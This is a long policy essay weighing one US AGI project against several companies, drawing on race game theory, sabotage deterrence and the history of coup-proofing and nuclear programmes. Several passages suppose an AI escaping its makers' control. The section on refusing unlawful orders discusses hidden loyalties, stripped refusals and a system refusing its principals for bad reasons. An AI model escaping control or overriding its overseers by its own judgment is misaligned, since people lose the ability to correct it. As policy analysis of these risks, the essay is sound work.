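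Several commenters thought the conclusion depended on that low estimate, because the division of power among people hardly matters if AI escapes human control. One of them compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe and others dangerous, and a single dangerous one could be catastrophic. If each of *n* projects has an independent chance *p* of a bad draw, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For five company projects with a 5% chance each, that is about 23%. A single project could be four times as dangerous as each of these and still be slightly safer than the five together.

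The weak part of this argument is its assumption that the projects are independent. The companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so if one is wrong about how to make AI safe, the others may well be wrong too. In that case, additional projects add much less risk. But where the danger comes from carelessness, the number of projects matters, because the most careless of five companies is likely to be worse than a typical one.

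Other commenters worried about who would lead the project. One feared that the president would pick an unqualified political figure. Another thought this so likely, if the project started soon, that there was no point in weighing the project's advantages. But distrust of the government also counts against leaving the work to several companies, since, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, that is a good option only if the same government regulates them well. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

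### The case for one project

Competition between several companies may not last. Hadshar and Davidson are very concerned that the leading company could automate its own research, outpace its rivals and gain a decisive advantage over everyone. They think regulators could prevent this, for example by requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. (Effective computing power takes account of better methods as well as more chips.) But regulators would have to impose that rule on what might by then be the most powerful company in the world.

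Rising costs could also reduce the number of developers. Hadshar and Davidson argue that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. This assumes competition leaves total revenue unchanged. A commenter noted that competition currently drives prices down to roughly the cost of running the models, and sometimes below it. Suppose a model cost $100 billion to train and would bring a monopolist $300 billion in revenue. If a price war cut total revenue to $150 billion, two developers would each take in $75 billion and lose $25 billion.

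Some people who work in AI already worry about the concentration of power in private companies. The Harrises asked several people about the chief executive of one unnamed laboratory, and most broadly agreed with a researcher who considered him power-hungry and unfit to run a government project. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that OpenAI's board only pretended to oversee the company, though some current employees disagreed. Because these opinions are anonymous, they are better evidence that insiders distrust their leaders than that the distrust is justified.

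Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier, in the name of safety. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete, not a government monopoly. But if he is right, keeping the companies separate would not guarantee outsiders access to the best AI either.

A legislature might also find one project easier to oversee. Congress would have one set of managers to question, and inspectors already have legal access to government agencies' records. Private laboratories are harder to monitor. Dozens of people in government and the laboratories told the Harrises that companies filter what officials learn and stop technical staff from speaking to them. One project might also be much easier to stop than several, as Forethought conceded in the discussion. Hastings-Woodhouse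 adds that a single project could set one threshold for pausing, whereas a company that adopts a strict threshold may lose to a competitor with a lax one.

Barnett and Scher oppose an American project overall, but they suggest that centralization may be crucial to preserving the state's monopoly on violence, meaning that only the state can lawfully use force. If a company's AI could defeat the army, the voters' choice of which government commands the army would matter much less.

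These are good reasons to give the legislature access to the laboratories, but whether they also support a merger depends on how willing the legislature is to investigate. If the president's party controls Congress, its committees may not want to inspect a single project, even though having everything in one place would make that easier. If there are several companies, some well-informed rivals still have their own reasons to speak up, even when Congress is compliant.

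The Harrises argue that a Chinese superintelligence would belong to Xi Jinping, while an American project would be much more likely to have checks and public oversight. That may be true, but a comparison with China does not show that one American project is better than several. They also write that American checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", which is a serious problem for anyone who plans to rely on them.

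### Safeguards and who could enforce them

The Harrises think the project must have checks in place before it needs them, because a few people could corrupt it before anyone had time to add them. That seems right, but checks that work at the start may fail once the project is more powerful than the people who are supposed to enforce them.

#### Divided authority

The Harrises start from nuclear command. Several people would have to approve major decisions, using codes and keys, and nobody would be allowed to question a highly persuasive AI on their own. They recognise that the comparison is imperfect. An officer in charge of a nuclear weapon can choose little more than whether to fire and where to aim, whereas people can give an AI almost any instruction, so someone would have to check the instructions too. The approvers would also need to be independent of each other. Coup-proofing divides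 power to protect the ruler, but the aim here is to protect everyone else from him, which won't work if he appoints all the people with keys.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design. The board of technical experts described earlier would vote at fixed points, such as before the project trained a model, before staff used it internally, and before it gained access to more data or computers. Each time, the developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Stopping would be much easier than continuing, because any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from higher up. The president could also order a halt.

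The board would do much less about abuse of power. Hastings-Woodhouse limits it to technical safety and leaves the strategic use of AI to others, partly so that the board does not become too powerful. A system that reliably helped a president spy on his opponents could therefore pass all of the board's tests. She says concentration of power needs serious attention but is beyond the scope of her paper.

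The president might also be able to remove the board's members, and if that happens whenever the board refuses a request, it will soon stop refusing. Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Senate confirms the members of the latter, and no more than three of its five seats can go to one party. But in June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said Trump had given no cause.

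#### Congress and the courts

Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one who monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. Inspectors general can read an agency's records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers. She also recommends a process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for staff who disagree with their managers about safety. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint, and a representative can present it to keep the employee anonymous.

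The law currently protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Such a danger is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about how likely AI's dangers are. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

Inspectors general depend on the president's willingness to follow the law. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress notice, but she did not reinstate them. Courts can order a project to stop, but they too depend on the executive, which employs the marshals who enforce their orders.

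Congress's strongest power is over money, and the Harrises' plan would weaken it. They note that big cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending, so they want private investors to keep funding AI capabilities in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. They also want the project to be able to carry money over from year to year, so that budget disputes would not interrupt it. These are sensible ways to keep the project going, but if Congress withheld its money in protest, the people overseeing the research would lose funding while the research itself kept its private funding.

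#### Limits on the project and access for outsiders

Congress could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson also consider a project that only does the main training of models and tests their safety, while private companies adapt the models and compete to sell them. This would leave the project with fewer ways to influence the public, though it would still have the most powerful models. They consider such rules weaker than real competition. A company that keeps its best model to itself may lose business even if no regulator notices, but a rule requiring the project to share its models works only while someone enforces it.

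The companies that sold the models would lose money if the project cut them off, so they would have a reason to lobby Congress or go to court. This check on the project would protect outsiders better if the companies received the weights instead of online access. The project could switch off online access in minutes, but it could not easily take back weights that a company had already copied. But handing over the weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from. The Harrises want an "offramp" that would bring the project's technology to ordinary Americans, but only where this would not compromise national security. The project's leaders would presumably have a large say in deciding whether it did.

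#### AI that refuses unlawful orders

The 2025 work on coups recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Such training would partly make up for the loss of people who might have refused.

The system would need to identify unlawful orders, but a president can usually find a lawyer to say his orders are legal. The people who train the system could also remove the refusals later, or keep a second copy that never had them. Independent experts would therefore have to inspect the training, look for hidden loyalties, and confirm that the system in use was the one they had inspected. Those experts would need access to the project and protection from dismissal, and the president might control both.

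Refusal also has a drawback for people who fear losing control of AI, because a system that can refuse a president for good reasons might refuse him for bad ones. Developers could limit refusals to orders such as canceling an election or using force against peaceful protesters. They would still have to build in these refusals before a leader with a reason to remove them took charge of the training.

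## Models of an international race, with distrust at home included

A government that wants few checks on its AI project can argue that a foreign rival leaves no time for them. How much choice the government really has depends on what each side would get by winning, by losing, and by holding back together. Game theorists assign numbers, called payoffs, to these outcomes and work out what each side would do to get the highest payoff. They can then change the payoffs to see where distrust of leaders would change a decision.

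### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

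A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0, if it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when µ is large, because a team then gains little by cutting safety. When µ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more skilled one.

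Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins 1/*n* of the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

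With µ = 1, two teams at maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.5 and run a 50% risk of disaster. If they halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero. Five teams at maximum enmity run an 80% risk.

The risk here depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity, so merging the American companies would not reduce it if the merger raised enmity enough. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But suppose, with invented numbers, that six teams with an enmity of 0.3 became one American project and one Chinese project with an enmity of 0.9. The product would be 1.8 before and after, and the risk would stay at 44%.

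More information usually makes the race more dangerous. For the two bitter enemies, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns the other's. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety, so a team that knows its lead is small takes few precautions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. By late 2026, companies published their test scores and Amodei could estimate their leads in months, so the version with public information now seems closer to reality.

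Extra teams increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and when every team knows the capabilities of all. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formula gives a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

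The model depends mainly on the assumption that the first AI decides the final outcome, since a team that could catch up later would have less reason to be reckless. It also treats each team as one person. Enmity represents distrust of rivals, but the model leaves out a team's distrust of its own leader, because a successful AI is always worth 1 to the team that builds it.

### The case against racing, on its own assumptions

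*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) does include domestic power. Katzke and Futerman accept, without defending, two assumptions behind the argument for an American race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who holds these assumptions should want to avoid the race.

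The advantage would be decisive even against a nuclear power only if military capability improved in a sudden leap, because gradual progress would give other states time to keep up or step in. But a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack first, and might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways an American project might avoid this. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Chinese espionage would shrink the American lead if it succeeded, and would leave China with more reason to attack if it failed.

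The next danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat any army would be a mortal threat to its makers if it escaped. The sudden leap needed for a decisive advantage would also leave them little time to learn to control it, and competition would rush them further.

Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the AI, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman therefore count the end of liberal democracy as the third danger. A race increases this danger because the project would have to work quickly and in secret, without public input.

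This last danger, the loss of democracy, is hard to reconcile with the assumption that states put survival first. A state can survive the end of its democracy, and the ruler who ended it might do very well. The danger is a reason for restraint only if decision-makers value democracy or must answer to people who do.

Winning the race can also bring less security than expected. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) points out that the United States had the atomic bomb to itself for only four years. The arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than it had ever been.

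### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does.

This game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the same weapon can involve both games. Building nuclear weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that has them alone can take things from its rival. Using them can be a stag hunt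 when both countries can destroy each other.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both sides hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too, so verification that is far from perfect could be enough.

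That result depends heavily on the low value given to a lone victory. A state that valued one at 20 would race despite a modest risk of disaster. To deter a state, the dangers have to outweigh whatever it hopes to gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman therefore overstate their case when they write that both countries would prefer not to build superintelligence if the dangers were "non-negligible".

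In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reduce the value of victory in a different way, by doubting that it would be decisive, since a rival could steal the leading model, learn from its answers, or attack the data centres. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other side races. After considering the dangers of racing and the doubts about victory, they lower the value of racing alone to 3 and the value when both race to 1.

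They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs it is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a nervous government might still choose it. Their stronger argument is that a government's choice affects its rival's. A government that races may persuade its rival that restraint is hopeless, and so cause the race it feared. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

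Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It will take the 10% risk. A citizen who thinks despotism at home would be just as bad would make the opposite choice if the chance that American leaders would abuse a controlled superintelligence exceeded about 11%, because the total risk of building it would then be above 20%.

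### A worked example with distrust at home

This example uses invented numbers. To a citizen, mutual restraint is worth 6 and a rival's victory is worth 0. A lone victory by the citizen's own country is worth 10 if its leaders use it lawfully and 0 if they abuse it. If the chance of abuse is *m*, a lone victory is worth 10(1 − *m*) on average.

If both countries race, a disaster worth 0 happens 20% of the time, and each country wins 40% of the time. Racing is therefore worth 4(1 − *m*) to the citizen. Stopping while the rival races is worth 0, because the rival wins.

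| Chance of abuse (*m*) | Value of a lone victory | Value if both race | Minimum chance of rival's restraint that justifies holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | None is enough |
| 0.2 | 8 | 3.2 | None is enough |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1.6 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.8 | 17% |

If *m*, the citizen's estimate of the chance that their own leaders will abuse the technology, is below 0.4, a lone victory is worth more than the payoff of 6 from mutual restraint, and the citizen faces a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.4, restraint is better as long as the rival also holds back, so the citizen faces a trust dilemma. The more citizens distrust their own leaders, the less they need to trust the rival for an agreement to be worth the risk. A citizen who puts the chance of abuse at 80% should accept restraint even if there is only a one in five chance that the rival will hold back.

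Distrust also raises the value of an agreement compared with a race. The difference is 6 − 4(1 − *m*), or 2 + 4*m*, which grows from 2 when the citizen trusts the leaders completely to 5.2 when *m* is 0.8. But on these numbers, distrust doesn't justify quitting the race without an agreement. Racing still beats stopping alone for any *m* below 1, because even a small chance of a lawful victory is better than a certain defeat.

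The advice against stopping alone depends on treating a rival's victory, abuse at home and a disaster as equally bad. If a disaster were worth −5 instead of 0, a citizen who put the chance of abuse above 75% would prefer to stop alone. The physicist Arthur Compton, whom Katzke and Futerman quote, similarly thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the atomic bomb.

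The example also assumes that a country racing alone can take its time and avoid disaster. If racing alone carried the same 20% risk, restraint would become the better choice at *m* = 0.25 instead of 0.4. So people who worry about AI escaping control need less distrust of their leaders to favour an agreement.

However, the leader, not the citizen, chooses the policy. He does not count his own abuse of power as a loss, so a lone victory is worth 10 to him whatever the public thinks of *m*. He faces a prisoner's dilemma even when most voters face a trust dilemma, and he will break an agreement if he thinks he won't be caught.

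Public distrust changes state policy only if the public can constrain the leader. If legislators, courts or voters could impose a penalty worth more than 4 on a leader who broke an agreement, he would do better to keep it. They would have to impose it before he won, because his victory might leave them too weak to punish him. A leader might also restrain himself if he feared that his own officers would take the system from him, which he would count as a loss.

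Constraining one leader isn't enough. If the rival leader faces no such constraint, he will race whatever the other country does, and the other country's best response is to race too. An agreement then needs some other way to deter him from cheating.

### The threat of sabotage

One such way is for each country to threaten to wreck the other's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI development at Meta.

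The attacks could escalate from secret interference with training to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. Beyond that, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. The three criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project, which rivals would have obvious reasons to see as a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman note that concentrating the work under extreme security could also leave it more vulnerable to a single attack.

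*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, asks how the United States would react if China took the lead and was close to building AI that could improve itself. A Chinese promise to use it peacefully would presumably not reassure many Americans. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make the same point about American promises to Russia. Foreign governments may see sabotage as better protection than a promise.

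Barnett and Scher cite Allied operations against the Nazi nuclear project and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean ones as precedents for sabotaging a weapons programme. They think a stable standoff would require each side to see what the other was doing and be able to sabotage it.

Unlike public distrust, sabotage directly threatens something the leader wants. Suppose that in the worked example a rival's sabotage succeeds with probability *q* and leaves the leader with 0. Racing alone is then worth 10(1 − *q*) to him, which is less than the 6 he gets from restraint if *q* exceeds 0.4. But if successful sabotage only returns him to the position he would have had under restraint, he gets 6 when it succeeds and 10 when it fails, so racing is never worse for him than restraint.

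Researchers at RAND have made much the same objection, pointing out that a state that gives up its AI programme ends up about as badly off as one whose programme a rival destroys. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. They think the threat might at least steer such a state towards less dangerous methods.

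In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only slow an AI programme, not destroy it, since engineers can go back to a saved copy of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never stopped them, though he admits that the sample is small. To deter a determined state, a rival might have to threaten targets beyond AI, which would be far more dangerous.

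It is also hard to say when sabotage would be justified. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, with AI that improves a little at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross. They expect superintelligence to arrive months or years after that point, which would leave time to act, but Abecassis thinks it could arrive too quickly for that.

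The evidence from 2026 favours the critics on this point, since AI has sped up research at Anthropic while people still direct it. If automation continues to advance gradually, a Chinese intelligence officer would struggle to tell when an American laboratory had crossed the line. Spies may not get a clear view at all, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the strategy's supporters admit. Threats could help states win the right to inspect each other's projects, but as the MIRI essay notes, states would need those inspections to know when to make the threats.

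A government might also doubt that its rival would dare to strike. The 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's progress and might start a war by mistake.

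Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without a doctrine of sabotage. They also say that critics rely too much on the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because sabotage aims to stop a project before it succeeds, not to retaliate afterwards. This is a fair reply to the comparison, but it does less to answer the fear of escalation, since the country that strikes first still has to face the response.

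The threat also would not necessarily make leaders more accountable at home. A president who took it seriously would have reason to hide the project, disperse it and put it under military guard. Such protections against Chinese spies could easily keep Congress from overseeing it.

All of this depends on superintelligence bringing a decisive advantage, or on leaders believing that it will. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would bring one, because progress may not come in a sudden jump, China may be able to steal the best models, and nuclear forces could probably be protected. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would offer complete dominance. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but a government also has less reason to build a single project.

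Belief in a decisive advantage could cause a race even if the advantage is an illusion. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the winner's lead will be overwhelming and lasting. They propose making the AI industry more resilient so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Mazarr also wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, but concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

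## How rulers who distrust their generals organise weapons programmes

A ruler who arms his country against a rival has to entrust the weapons to others, and a force strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

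The head of a single AI project could pose the same danger to a ruler as a general. A distrustful ruler could split the work among rivals, so that nobody controlled enough of it to threaten him, or keep it together and put a personal loyalist in charge. No government has yet run such a project, so the closest evidence comes from armies, secret police and nuclear weapons programmes.

### Why a foreign threat can keep generals loyal

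A general who seizes power also inherits the enemy. In Mali, the officers who overthrew the president in March 2012 still had a Tuareg rebellion to fight. McMahon and Slantchev think this is missing from the dilemma, which seems to imply that a worse foreign threat raises the risk of a coup because the ruler needs a stronger army.

In their model, a general's strength *x* is his competence multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, and the outside threat has a strength of *T*. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the combined strength, so a coup succeeds with probability *x*/(*x* + 1), and the general then defeats the outside threat with probability *x*/(*x* + *T*). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth *b*, and defeat is worth 0. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

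*T* ≥ (*x*/*c*)[*x*/(*x* + 1) − *b* − *c*].

For their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.3. With these values, a ruler facing a known threat of 4 does best to choose a general with a strength of 4. The general's expected payoff is 0.125 if he stays loyal and 0.1 if he attempts a coup, so he stays loyal. But if the threat turns out to be only 1, the same general's expected payoff is 0.2 from loyalty and 0.34 from a coup. A ruler who knew that the threat was 1 would have limited the general's strength to about 2.2, just low enough to keep him loyal.

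A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup, though sometimes only by weakening the army. The danger comes when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates it gives the general enough strength to rebel. One who underestimates it avoids a coup but makes defeat by the enemy more likely. For example, a general with a strength of 2.2 has only a 35% chance of defeating a threat of 4, compared with 50% for the stronger general.

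An AI project would widen this gap in knowledge between the ruler and the people running the programme. Its managers would understand far better than the ruler how close a foreign rival was, yet the ruler would decide how many chips they got based on his own estimate of the rival's progress.

A foreign enemy also does less to restrain a general as he grows stronger. With the same values of *b* and *c*, a general with a strength of 100 stays loyal only if the threat is at least 147. McMahon and Slantchev had ordinary armies in mind, but their formula suggests that if superintelligence brought a decisive military advantage, the race with a rival would do little to keep the person in command of it loyal. He would have little to fear from foreign enemies after a coup.

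Many scholars think rulers deal with the dilemma by appointing loyal but mediocre generals. McMahon and Slantchev disagree, because a capable general costs the ruler no more than a poor one and wastes less money. They argue that a ruler does better to appoint the most capable officer from a group that already benefits from the regime, and then limit his resources.

McMahon and Slantchev tested whether Saddam Hussein removed his able generals once the war with Iran ended in 1988, as he should have if he had tolerated them only because he needed them to fight it. Of the 27 senior commanders from the last two years of the war, 19 still had the same job or a better one by 1990 or 1991. Two had retired, two had died, and the other four could not be traced. This is one small group in one country, but it does not look like a purge. Saddam had started the war with party loyalists in command, apparently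 because he believed that a good party member would also make a good commander, and they fought badly.

### Dividing the forces

Coup-proofing often involves building a second armed force to watch the first. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this after decades of frequent coups in the region. They gave sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to the regime. They also had several security agencies watch the army and one another, and spent heavily to keep these forces content.

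The second army only has to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital, not to win a civil war, and it should answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command. Saddam's Republican Guard began as a small force of this kind and grew to 28 brigades during the war with Iran, far too many for him to fill with men from his home town. After the 1991 Gulf War he created a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect himself from the regular Republican Guard.

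More surprisingly, these rulers also trained their regular officers well. Quinlivan argues that skilled officers can better judge how much force a coup would need, so they would want more units on their side, and each additional conspirator makes discovery more likely.

Political scientists call the use of rival forces counterbalancing. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested it with 16 case studies and data on security forces in many countries over time. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who used it, mainly because some soldiers had a reason to resist. Members of a presidential guard, for example, can expect a new regime to demote or disband them. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, 12 of the 16 attempts failed, and the case studies gave much less support to the idea that rival forces work by making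 it harder for plotters to coordinate.

Making coups fail is different from preventing them. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, finds that resentment of new counterbalancing forces can provoke the regular army into further attempts. Gutmann, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, says his own research also left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, similarly finds that coups became rarer and rulers lasted longer, but the risk of falling to a coup at some point during those long reigns stayed high.

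Quinlivan's history also shows the danger of relying on one loyalist. In 1973 Iraq's ruling party had a single security chief, Nazim Kzar, who almost overthrew the government despite poor planning and little political support. The regime then created more security agencies. In Syria, President Hafez al-Asad gave his brother Rifaat command of the largest force in Damascus. When Hafez fell ill, he began to suspect that Rifaat wanted to replace him, and in early 1984 troops loyal to each brother faced each other in the capital for weeks. Hafez had other special units to call on, and Rifaat eventually went into exile in Geneva.

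Rulers can also share power with their commanders instead of setting them against one another. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that this works in regimes founded by rebels, because leaders and commanders who fought together for years have good reason to believe each other's promises. China's Communist Party came to power through rebellion, but the recent dismissals in its high command suggest that such trust may not outlast the founders.

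### Which dictators seek the bomb

Nuclear weapons can protect a ruler from foreign enemies without a stronger army. Way and Weeks (2014) argue in *Making It Personal* that this makes them especially attractive to personalist dictators, who personally control the army, the party and government appointments. The scientists who build the weapons are unlikely to stage a coup. A personalist dictator also has few colleagues who can object to the cost.

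Earlier studies compared democracies with dictatorships and found almost no difference in how often they sought nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks thought this comparison hid differences among dictatorships. They used questions such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces, and whether people needed his favour to get high office, to identify which dictatorships were personalist.

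In a draft of *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) found that from 1946 to 2009 personalist dictatorships were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years in power by one list of programme dates and 7% by another, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other governments. After Way and Weeks controlled for the number of neighbouring countries, military resources and income, and excluded the smallest economies, the odds of pursuing the bomb were about five or six times as high under personalist rule.

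Part of this difference could come from incompetence, because a government that pursues the bomb for 30 years and fails adds 30 years to the total. By one list, Libya did so from 1970 to 2003. Way and Weeks therefore separately analysed when programmes began. In one version, a personalist dictatorship was about 2.5 times as likely as another government to start a programme in a given year. This result is less certain than the others because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some versions are not statistically significant by the usual standard.

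The leader's background may explain some of the pattern. According to research described on Arms Control Wonk (2015), former rebels are five times as likely to pursue nuclear weapons as similar leaders who never rebelled. Many personalist dictators first took power by force, so it is hard to separate the effect of personalist rule from that of the leader's background.

*Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas* (McDermott, 2023) summarises what the political scientists Vipin Narang and Scott Sagan call the personalist paradox: the weak institutions that leave a dictator free to start a nuclear programme also make it hard for him to sustain a large industrial project. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, has similarly argued that regimes run through personal favours take longer to build a bomb, because political interference disrupts the scientists' work.

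But personal rule and weak institutions do not always go together. Way and Weeks point out that Stalin dominated the Soviet Union personally but had a highly developed bureaucracy beneath him.

### Five nuclear programmes

Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin gave control of the Soviet bomb project to a committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police. The Americans had put an army general in charge of theirs. Beria could supply prison labour, and he used stolen American information to check what his scientists told him. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria's methods and left the project, but Igor Kurchatov and most of the other scientists stayed. They tested a bomb in August 1949.

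As a safeguard against disloyalty, Stalin took the daily running of the secret police away from Beria within months of giving him the bomb project, and soon put a rival, Viktor Abakumov, in charge of state security. Beria kept the project, but it was little use to him in a struggle for power. In June 1953, three months after Stalin's death, Beria's colleagues had army officers arrest him. They accused him, among other things, of arranging to test a hydrogen bomb without telling them.

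Germany's wartime uranium work was much more divided. The army, the state research council and the Post Office all sponsored nuclear research, and teams under Werner Heisenberg and Kurt Diebner competed for the same uranium and heavy water. Neither team achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Hitler took little interest in the programme and did not divide it to protect himself from his generals, so its failure can't be blamed on his distrust of them. The army concluded in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never made a full industrial effort to build one.

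Pakistan developed nuclear weapons despite competition between two organisations. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto let the metallurgist A. Q. Khan set up a uranium enrichment laboratory outside the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which Khan had accused of being too slow. The laboratory and the commission became bitter rivals and eventually worked on competing bomb designs and missiles. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. But Khan's independence made him hard to supervise, and he sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

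Bhutto seems to have created the second laboratory to speed up the work, not to protect himself from a coup. He tried to prevent a coup by building up a paramilitary Federal Security Force, which the army resented, and by promoting General Zia-ul-Haq over more senior officers, apparently because he thought Zia harmless. Zia overthrew him in 1977 and had him hanged two years later. The nuclear programme continued under the army.

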